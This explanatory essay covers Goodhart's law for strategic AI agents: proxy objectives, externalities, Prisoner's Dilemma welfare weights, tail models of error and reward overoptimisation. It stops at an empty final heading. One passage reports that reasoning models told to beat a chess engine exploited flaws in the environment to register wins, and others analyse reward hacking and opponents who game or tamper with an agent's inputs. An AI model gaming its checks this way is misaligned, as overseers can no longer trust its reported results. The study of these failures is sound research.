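# Goodhart's law in strategic AI agents: planning for payoff, for welfare or within safety limits

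## What does an agent's objective leave out when its plans affect others?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once someone uses it as a target. A school whose future depends on its test scores, for example, tends to start teaching to the test. The same problem arises for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective. It takes a particular form when those agents are strategic, which means they play games, set prices, bargain or run a business, and the result of each action depends on how other people and programs respond. Such an agent needs a number to compare its plans, such as points, profit or signed contracts, and that number usually stands in for something broader that nobody managed to write down.

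An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of the principal's goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citations for good research. Principals have good reason to use proxies because, as Neth explains, nobody can write down an objective broad enough to capture everything a person values. But an objective narrow enough to write down, such as money, leaves out most of what the person values. The omissions may include the principal's other aims and the interests of other people.

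### Planning as a loop

In the simplest form of planning, an agent lists its possible actions, predicts how others will respond to each, scores the results and takes the action with the highest score. An agent that looks further ahead repeats these steps for later moves. The number of future moves it simulates is its planning depth.

Suppose a program buys timber for a furniture maker. The load is worth 120 to the firm, and the program can offer 80 or 100. It predicts that the supplier, who is short of cash, will accept either. It scores each offer as value minus price, which gives 40 and 20, so it offers 80. The timber cost the supplier 90. The program may have this figure in its data, and may have used it to predict that a desperate seller would sell at a loss. But the score doesn't include the supplier's loss of 10, so the loss doesn't count against the lower offer. If the scoring step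 also excluded any deal below the supplier's cost, the program would offer 100, with the same options and predictions.

Mistakes elsewhere in the loop matter too. An agent cannot take an action missing from its list, and a bad forecast leads to a bad choice. But only the scoring step determines what counts as a better result, so improving the forecasts without changing the score mostly makes the program better at finding suppliers who will accept 80.

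The notation of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward, also separates the environment from the reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) first defines an environment by its possible situations, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and then adds a reward. Two different rewards in the same environment can rank the same courses of action in opposite orders.

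### Where Goodhart's law comes from

In 1970, the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which meant that interest rates alone could control the growth of money, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. As Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997), the relationship for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of regime, because banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relationship for narrow money, which the Bank was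 not using as its main gauge, held up. Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart made this observation in a joking footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) write in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it as a means of control.

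The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is looser than the original and applies well beyond central banking. Work on AI usually has a more specific pattern in mind. As Karwowski and colleagues describe it, optimising a proxy at first improves the true objective too, but past a certain point further optimisation makes the true objective worse, and this decline is the Goodhart effect. In their example, exam results ordinarily reflect knowledge of the subject, but a student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises the mark without improving the student's knowledge. The law does not imply that every proxy is harmful. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy helps the intended goal from cases where it does damage.

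### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of this theory has only one decision-maker in it. Neth lists strategic interaction among the factors that the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* omits. Game theory supplies the missing part, and its standard starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, which is simply the score that player receives. Here A's payoff comes first:

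| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When A runs the planning loop, it chooses to defect whatever it predicts B will do. If A predicts that B will cooperate, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If A predicts that B will defect, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. B faces the same payoffs, so it defects too. Each player then scores 1, though both would have scored 3 if they had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

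A's forecast of B and its arithmetic are both correct, so better prediction would not help. A would cooperate if it ranked outcomes by the sum of the two payoffs, because cooperating then beats defecting by 6 to 5 when B cooperates and by 5 to 2 when B defects.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. If A then defects while B cooperates, A gains 2 and B loses 3, so that move is not a Pareto improvement. It is exploitation, which means gaining at another's expense by using that party's trust, cooperation or ignorance. Mutual defection is bad for both players but exploits neither, since neither is cooperating. An exploitative outcome can still count as efficient under the Pareto standard, because once A has 5 and B has 0, every available change makes A worse off.

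An agent's exploitability is how much others can gain by defecting against it instead of cooperating. Defecting against a player that always cooperates earns 2 extra points in every round. The planner that maximises the sum of payoffs is just as exploitable, since it cooperates even with a defector. If a player instead cooperates until its counterpart defects and then defects for good, a counterpart that defects from the first round earns 5 points in that round and 1 in each later round. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 per round, so its gain is gone by the end of the second round and it is behind from the third.

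The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Each player does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Many real conflicts have this order. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models, includes a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. Both states do better under shared limits than in an arms race, but each does best by racing alone. Across the set's 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, 15 models chose the action that serves the combined payoff 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

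Both models played the same game, so the difference comes from how they handled it, but their choices alone are not enough to identify which step of the loop differed. A model that cooperates may be counting the rival's outcome in its score, or it may be predicting that a rival in an identical position will choose as it does. The case for defection assumed that A's choice does not affect its forecast of B's. If A instead expects B to match its choice, even a purely selfish A will compare 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperate.

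### Whose payoffs count

Comparing outcomes for a group requires a welfare function, which combines the payoffs of everyone counted into one number. Cobben and colleagues use three standard ones: the sum of the payoffs, the smallest payoff, and the product of the payoffs, with each payoff in the product measured from the worst that player could receive. For mutual cooperation in the table above, these are 6, 3 and 9. Different functions can rank different outcomes as best, and choosing among them raises its own problems. All three require first deciding whose payoffs to count.

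An externality is a harm or benefit to someone whose interests the decision-maker's objective does not count. The timber supplier's loss is one, and so is B's loss of 3 when A scores only its own payoff and defects. If A scores the sum of both payoffs, the effect on B is no longer an externality in this sense, even if it is just as large, because A's objective now counts it.

### The proxy gap and the externality gap

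A firm wants lasting revenue, but it pays its sales agent a fixed sum for each signed contract. The agent could be a person, or a program that ranks its plans by the number of signed contracts they would produce.

Suppose the agent doubles its signatures by promising a discount that does not exist. Customers sign, see their first bill and cancel. Revenue has not gone up, and after refunds and complaints it may well have gone down. We call this difference between the agent's score and what the principal wants the proxy gap.

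Now suppose the agent looks for customers who do not read small print and signs them up to an overpriced three-year plan with a stiff exit fee. Hardly anyone cancels, and both the count and revenue go up. The firm gets what it wanted at the customers' expense. We can call this the externality gap, where the principal reaches its goal but the harm falls on people whose interests are not part of that goal.

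Only the proxy gap is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the law is about a measure diverging from the goal it stands for. In the case of the three-year plan, signatures tracked revenue throughout. The two problems are easy to confuse because both produce a rising score and many angry customers, but they need different repairs. The firm can deal with the false discount by rewarding the agent only for contracts that last a year, and it has a strong incentive to do so because it is losing money. That change does not help customers on the three-year plan, and it may even add to their number, since an agent rewarded only for lasting contracts does best with customers who cannot leave.

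A model that Goodhart himself co-wrote fully separates the two gaps. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting an outcome, as a lender might publish a credit score. People want a high prediction and can inflate their data at a cost. Suppose one characteristic has weight β in the formula, and inflating it by *a* costs *ca*²/2. The best amount to inflate is then β/*c*, which raises the prediction by β²/*c* and costs the person β²/(2*c*). A naive statistician overestimates everybody, which is an example of Goodhart's law. But a statistician who foresees the inflation can subtract β²/*c* from every prediction, making the forecasts as accurate as they would have been on uninflated data.

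The correction closes the proxy gap completely but still leaves people worse off. With β = 2 and *c* = 1, each person inflates by 2, gains 4 points, loses the same 4 points to the correction and ends up with a net loss of 2, the cost of inflating. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because a person who reports honestly avoids that cost but still loses 4 points to the correction.

Hennessy and Goodhart treat the costs people bear when they inflate their data as an externality. Statisticians often add a penalty that shrinks a formula's weights, to keep it from fitting noise. Smaller weights also give people less reason to inflate their data. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that in ridge regression, a common technique, when everyone faces the same costs of inflating data, a planner who counted those costs would choose a heavier penalty than a statistician who correctly minimises prediction error alone.

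Which gap a case belongs to depends on what the goal was. Neth's model describes the state of the world as a set of features, which can include the well-being of particular people. The true goal depends on all the features and the proxy on only some. Neth compares the omitted features to parties in a bargaining problem whose concerns the proxy does not represent. So if the firm meant to treat its customers well, and took signatures as a sign of customer satisfaction as well as revenue, the three-year plan is a case of the proxy gap and a Goodhart problem in the full sense, though the harm to customers is the same either way.

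Neth's framework allows the true goal to be a moral one, so one could define it in every case as the good of everyone. Every harmful externality would then be a Goodhart problem, but calling it one would not show who has a reason to fix it. A firm that loses money on cancelled contracts will eventually correct its own proxy, but a firm that profits from its customers' losses has no reason to do so unless law, competition or conscience gives it one.

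The broader reading fits some principals. A legislature may let firms seek profit because it expects competition to make profit depend on serving customers well. Profit is then the legislature's proxy, and the proxy fails when a firm chooses the overpriced plan, even though the plan is a success for the firm, with an externality. To claim that an agent has run into Goodhart's law, one therefore has to specify the principal whose goal the score stood for.

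## Why can pursuing a proxy harder make the real outcome worse?

Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource to divide. It keeps *x* and leaves 10 − *x* to others, and its score is *x*. The true value of a division is given by the welfare function √*x* + √(10 − *x*), which counts both sides. An extra unit adds less value for a side that already has plenty.

| Agent keeps (proxy) | Others get | True value |
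|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between 0 and 5, the score and the true value rise together, so the score looks like a good guide over this range. Past 5, each unit the agent takes is worth more to the others than to the agent, so the true value falls. The loss is small at first: moving from 5 to 8 lowers the true value by 0.23, while moving from 8 to 10 lowers it by another 1.08. At 10, the agent has a perfect score, but the true value is no better than if it had kept nothing. If the agent had started from an equal split, every additional unit it took would have lowered the true value.

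### What happens to the things a proxy omits

In this example, the agent can raise its score only by taking from a quantity that the score ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that something similar happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's proxy covers only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, and more of any attribute in the proxy raises the score. Every attribute uses up resources, so once these run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually maximizes the proxy.

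According to their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute is still above its floor in that state. Lowering it slightly would leave the score unchanged but free some resources, which the robot could spend on an attribute that the proxy covers. That would raise the score, so the robot could not have settled there. In the ten-unit example, the agent can raise its score by taking more as long as the others have anything left.

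Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. In the simulation, the designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually drops whichever two attributes are in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, the designers do best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. Utility drops because maximising revenue and engagement alone gives about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

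Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum does not always cause a disaster, because the minimum may be comfortable or gains elsewhere may make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. They prove that, under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

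Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when maximising the proxy improves the outcome. Suppose the true value is the sum of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The condition holds whether the world started with 3 of each or 2 of each, but the total falls from 6 to 4.25 in the first case and rises from 4 to 4.25 in the second, where there was less beauty to lose before reaching the floor of zero. The condition is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it, and proxies can surely fail even with such a limit.

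Neth proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, the first theorem implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The ten-unit example passes the test from every starting division except the two extremes. Actual Balance is easier to apply than the original condition because it only requires comparing the present with states in which the omitted feature is at its floor.

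### When the omitted feature is someone else's welfare

If the omitted feature is a counterpart's welfare, the first theorem implies that a thorough planner leaves the counterpart with as little as possible. That minimum depends on things outside the objective, such as the law or the counterpart's other options. The timber supplier described earlier accepted 80 because it was short of cash. If a rival buyer had offered 95, the program would have had to pay at least that much.

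The theorem also assumes that the counterpart's welfare competes with the score for resources. In business this is often only partly true. A supplier that goes bankrupt cannot deliver next year, so a program that plans several years ahead may score higher by keeping the supplier solvent. The supplier then gets only as much as future deliveries justify. So deeper planning can protect counterparts or harm them, depending on how much their welfare affects the agent's own score.

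Few agents ignore everything outside their score. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that has limited effort to spend and is guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the principal's real objective. They prove that such an agent still puts too little effort into what the evaluation misses, and they credit the core of this result to Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on agents with several tasks. In the ten-unit example, an agent that gives the others' term half its proper weight keeps 8 units and leaves 2, for a true value of 4.24, which is a much smaller loss than complete neglect causes.

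Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because two tools used together can go wrong in ways that need a separate check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. However, this argument gives every dimension equal weight, and leaving an interaction unchecked does little harm when few results depend on it.

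Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes, which is less restrictive than forbidding the robot to touch the omitted attributes. At each point, the person works out which attributes would add the most value for the resources they use, and puts those in the proxy. If the agent in the ten-unit example starts with 1 unit, its own share is the right proxy until it reaches 5. The others' share then matters just as much, and the person should stop. This method is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Neth adds that the person must be able to measure how much every attribute matters at every point, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

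### Why the reversal can be sudden

Diminishing returns explain the decline in the ten-unit example, but Karwowski and colleagues show that a proxy can turn harmful even without them. They describe each policy, or complete way of behaving, by how often the agent takes each action in each situation when following it. Every policy corresponds to a point in a shape with flat sides, and any reward rises at a constant rate in one direction across that shape. The angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's direction measures how far the two disagree. When the angle is zero, both rewards give the same ranking of policies.

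A walker in a room wants to get as far north as possible but follows an arrow that points north-east. Each step along the arrow also brings the walker further north, until the walker reaches a wall that runs two metres east for every metre south. Sliding along the wall still makes progress in the arrow's direction, because the two metres gained to the east outweigh the one lost to the north, but it takes the walker further from the real goal of getting north.

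Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path, straight at first and then along one wall after another. With each new wall, the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance, so the path turns further from the proxy's direction and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

To find out how often the true reward falls, they built four kinds of small artificial environment: grids to cross, grids with a cliff edge where the agent may slip, environments with random transitions, and branching trees. For each environment, they randomly generated a true reward and a second reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies of varying quality. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the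 experiments, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". The effect was milder in short-sighted agents, which suggests that deeper planning may not cure the problem.

Their remedy is to stop early. The method requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent continues only while the proxy is rising fast enough that no true reward within that angle could be falling. Suppose the walker knows only that the goal lies within 45 degrees of the arrow. Crossing the floor is safe, but sliding along the wall is not, because it would take the walker away from a goal due north. The walker therefore stops at the wall, even though the goal might equally be due east, in which case every further step along the wall would have helped.

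Stopping early prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also gave up, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It can even leave the true reward lower than fully optimising the proxy would. If the real angle is larger than the assumed limit, the method may give no protection. It therefore suits cases where a reversal would be much worse than a missed gain.

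### When errors are extreme

Another approach looks only at what the agent selects, not at how it searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score of each option as its true value plus an error. Optimising means keeping only the highest-scoring options, and optimising harder means keeping a smaller fraction of all the options. The effect on true value depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme true values and extreme errors occur.

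Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of a thousand business plans, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every score is within 0.05 of the plan's true value, the agent's pick will be worth at most 0.1 less than the best plan. But if a billing glitch adds 100 to the score of one randomly chosen plan, the agent will pick that plan, and its true value will be 0.5 on average, the same as if the agent had picked at random.

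El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out this contrast for several distributions, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the true value. When both follow bell curves, the true value keeps improving as selection gets stronger, although the score gets worse at telling the top options apart. When the true value has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, the true value climbs and then levels off. Huge errors are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve. If the error follows a power law and the true value has an upper limit, the true value rises and then falls back to where it would have been with no selection. When both follow power laws, optimisation works very well if the true value has the heavier tail, but makes the true value worse if the error does.

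Even a high correlation between score and true value may not make it safe to select only the highest-scoring options. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 makes it risky to keep less than the top 49% of options. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender that changes its user's tastes. Over 100 rounds, the program proposes content and the user asks for more or less of some quality, but the user's answer depends partly on what the program has already shown. The designers' test underestimates how strongly users get hooked. Test scores and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate programs, but the program with the highest test score (61,099) delivers a real satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the most satisfying program. El-Mhamdi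 and Hoang warn that such a simple model is not compelling evidence of what happens in practice, but it does show that a user's reactions to the agent can cause an extreme error.

Independence is an especially strong assumption for strategic agents, because the plans with the most inflated scores may also do the most harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and defines four possible outcomes of extreme optimisation.

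| Outcome | What happens to the true value | A setting that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though the score stops distinguishing the top options | Bell curves for both, with the true value varying more than the error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed independent error |
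| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true value is lowest |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case where the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top options. Under the newer definition, the billing glitch is only a weak failure, because the true value falls back to the average but not below it.

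Majka and El-Mhamdi solve two cases in which the error depends on the true value. In the first, both follow bell curves, and the outcome is benign as long as the true value varies more than the error, however the two are related. For example, if the error has a quarter of the true value's variance and is uncorrelated with it, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of true value. The second case is the strong failure in the table. There, the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because only a very low true value can then produce an enormous error. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse when the error depends on the true value. Neither case has a heavy-tailed true value, the setting in which the results with independent errors were most encouraging.

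### What opponents add

These models describe how far a score and a goal can diverge, but the causes vary. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may tend to be long, but a program that learns to write longer answers does not make them better.

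The fourth cause is adversarial Goodhart, in which somebody games the proxy on purpose. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the taxonomy and attributes the gaming to adversaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term to the agent itself, but treats the danger as a future one because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores. Newer models can. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests in which researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

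In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) argues that failures among several optimising parties are more complex and less well understood than failures of a single agent, and that they already occur largely unnoticed. The paper sorts these multiparty failures into five kinds.

Each of these could happen in the timber trade. Accidental steering might occur when two purchasing programs react to the same prices and together move the market in a way neither program had forecast. A coordination failure might occur if both ordered from one mill and left it unable to supply either. In adversarial misalignment, a supplier might work out how a program scores offers and look for cases it scores incorrectly. A supplier could also spoof the program's inputs with false information about costs, or filter them by giving only selected information.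 In the last kind, an opponent would hack the program or co-opt its goal, tampering with the objective itself.

An opponent can choose the gap between an option's score and its true value, which the tail models treat as a fixed property of the option. Once suppliers learn that the program offers less to sellers who are short of cash, each has a reason to look solvent, and the program's reliance on its forecasts makes them less accurate. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that their analysis leaves out adversaries of this kind, so its benign cases offer little reassurance when an opponent supplies the options. Hiding distress makes the program's score less reliable, but it also gets the supplier a better price, which can protect the supplier, whose interests the score leaves out.

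### Is strong failure the default?

Maier and colleagues conclude that strong failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, and they call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. Some discrepancy between what the developer wants and what training produces is certain. The training objective is only a proxy for the developer's goal, and training never satisfies even the proxy exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops short of the best solution. Nobody can write the true goal down, so nobody can measure the discrepancy's tail or predict where further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues also doubt that the tail is thin enough for safety, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

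The premises about error and misspecification are hard to dispute, but the step from them to strong failure is much weaker. If we don't know the shape of a tail, we have no reason to assume it is heavy rather than light. Many unconstrained dimensions can produce extremes in the true value as well as in the error, and when the two are independent, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that much may depend on whether the goal's own extremes are mostly good or mostly bad. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi solved two cases in which the error and the true value are dependent, and one of them was benign.

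The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues also count against the claim, though less than they seem to. About four in five showed no drop, even though any decline from the peak counted as one, a much lower bar than a fall to the minimum. But the experiments used randomly drawn rewards in toy environments, so the share of drops doesn't estimate the risk in real systems. The environments were also small and finite, so they couldn't produce the unlimited errors behind the worst tail results. The experiments show that not every imperfect proxy backfires, but they can't show what is normal for a general-purpose model.

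The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* trained a language model against a learned reward model, the proxy, and measured its performance by a "gold standard" reward. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results, performance rose and then fell, but the effect was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data, so a better proxy reduced the drop.

There is also some disagreement about whether anyone can predict the turning point. Karwowski and colleagues think that a developer with an expensive way of judging the true reward, such as expert opinion, could estimate the angle between the true reward and the proxy. That is realistic for a firm checking whether its contracts are sound, but much less so for a developer trying to satisfy human preferences in general.

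The case for limiting how hard an agent pursues a proxy doesn't depend on the claim about what happens by default. If nobody can rule out a catastrophic turning point, and the damage would be irreversible, caution makes sense even if the probability is modest. But anyone arguing from high stakes must also count what caution gives up, which the losses from early stopping suggest can be a lot.

### Are proxies themselves to blame?

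Despite the title *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth allows that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. The theorems concern a fixed proxy that an agent pursues to its limit, and most of the bad outcomes they describe occur only in the long run.

Pursuing the true goal instead of a proxy takes work, because somebody must find out what the goal is and measure it. Neth compares the value this work uses up with the value lost by using the proxy. In the example of happiness and beauty, the best feasible total is about 6.64 and the proxy delivers 4.25, so the proxy is the better choice if measuring beauty uses up more than 2.39. The proxy also improves on doing nothing, which would leave the starting amounts of 2 of each.

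Neth's most modest remedy is to pursue the best proxy available, monitor whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This doesn't require an exact measure of the true goal, but somebody has to notice the decline. Neth admits that this is often hard, since the effects may come late or have other causes.

With strategic agents, the people who notice the decline may also be unable to stop the agent. The timber supplier knows at once that it has sold at a loss, but a firm that wants only cheap timber sees nothing get worse.

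## How much must a planner value others before it stops exploiting them?

The timber program offers 80 because its score leaves out the supplier's payoff. The simplest fix is to include it, so that the program maximises (1 − λ) × its own payoff + λ × the supplier's payoff, where λ, its weight on others, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the program counts only its own payoff, and at λ = 0.5 it counts both equally, so it ranks plans as if it were maximising their sum.

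A small weight λ on the supplier's payoff may not change the firm's offer. Raising the offer from 80 to 100 costs the firm 20 and gives the supplier 20, so the higher offer scores better only if λ is above 0.5. With λ at 0.3, the program still offers 80. In general, a planner gives up *c* to provide *b* to someone else when λ exceeds *c*/(*c* + *b*). This threshold is 0.5 for any change in price, because one side gains exactly what the other loses. A smaller weight can prevent exploitation that destroys value, because the victim loses more than the planner gains.

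### The thresholds in a single round

Suppose a planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section expects the other player to cooperate. Cooperating scores 3 whatever λ is, since both players get 3. Defecting gives the planner 5 and the other player 0, which scores 5(1 − λ), so cooperating scores higher when λ is above 0.4. If the planner expects the other player to defect, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1, so cooperating scores higher when λ is above 0.2.

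| Weight on others (λ) | Against a cooperator (own payoff, other's payoff) | Against a defector (own payoff, other's payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defects (5, 0) | Defects (1, 1) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Defects (5, 0) | Cooperates (0, 5) |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperates (3, 3) | Cooperates (0, 5) |

In the middle row, the planner exploits players who cooperate and rewards players who defect, because cooperating with a defector takes a smaller sacrifice and helps the other player more. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the planner's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers the planner's by 1 and raises the other's by 4. If two planners with λ at 0.3 meet, each does best by doing the opposite of what it expects from the other. If neither randomises, the only stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one cooperates and the other defects, even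 though neither planner is purely selfish.

A planner with λ above 0.4 cooperates with everyone, including a purely selfish player, who takes 5 and leaves it with 0. It does so even when it correctly predicts that the other player will defect. With λ at 0.6, being exploited scores 3 and mutual defection scores 1, because the other player's gain of 4 outweighs the planner's own loss of 1.

In this game, a planner exploits cooperators if its weight on others is below 0.4, and defectors exploit it if that weight is above 0.2, so no fixed weight avoids both problems. With other payoffs, some weights can avoid both. If the payoff were 4 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection, the thresholds would be 0.25 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, and any planner with a weight between them would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

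A contract can produce similar incentives without leaving the cooperator with nothing. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider players who commit in advance to hand over part of their payoffs. They calculate the largest share each player can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the other does. For a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting alone earns 4 and the other payoffs are as above, that share is 75%, which corresponds to λ = 0.25. In the 3, 0, 5, 1 game it is 60%. If both players hand over 40% and one defects alone, the defector keeps 3 of its 5 points and the cooperator receives 2. Without a contract, a planner with λ = 0.4 that cooperated with a defector would receive nothing, because λ changes only how the planner ranks outcomes. But a contract protects the cooperator only if the other player signs it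 too.

With more players, the answer also depends on whose payoffs each player values. In a three-player version where each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour, Willis and colleagues find that players can keep three quarters of their own payoffs and still cooperate if they share only with the player whose choice affects them, but only three fifths if they must share equally with everyone.

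### What happens when two such planners keep meeting

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested this objective in repeated games with the same 3, 0, 5, 1 payoffs. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which in these experiments is essentially the λ-weighted payoff with its sign reversed. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from the history of play, scores its own two possible actions and usually takes the better one. The choice is partly random, so it is close to a coin flip when the scores are nearly equal.

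The agents can also switch on a learning module. It infers from the partner's moves how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent it is and what weight it puts on others. Each pair played 100 rounds. When both agents had the same λ and looked one move ahead, the average share of rounds that ended in mutual cooperation was:

| λ of both agents | Without learning | With learning |
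|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The single-round thresholds explain most of this pattern. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating beats defecting by 5λ − *p* − 1. Agents that keep cooperating come to expect cooperation, so *p* is near 1 and λ must exceed about 0.4. Because the choice is noisy, λ must be somewhat higher before cooperation becomes reliable, and mutual cooperation passes 80% only at λ = 0.5.

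The results against a fixed partner are less consistent. In two sets of runs without learning, an agent with λ at 0.2 played a partner at 0.7. Both cooperated in 49% of rounds in one set and 1.8% in the other. The 1.8% result fits the thresholds better, since a partner at 0.7 nearly always cooperates and an agent at 0.2 should exploit it. The 49% result would make sense if the agent wrongly expected its partner to defect.

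Unequal weights led to exploitation. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at λ = 0.6 with a purely selfish one, the selfish agent earned 4.99 points more per round on average. In a separate test against a program that always defects, the agent at λ = 0.6 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning 0 per round while the partner earned 5. The design doesn't let the agent lower λ in response to what it learns about its partner. Albarracin and colleagues propose adjusting λ to the partner's behaviour but have not yet tested this in the model.

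### Prediction, planning depth and concern

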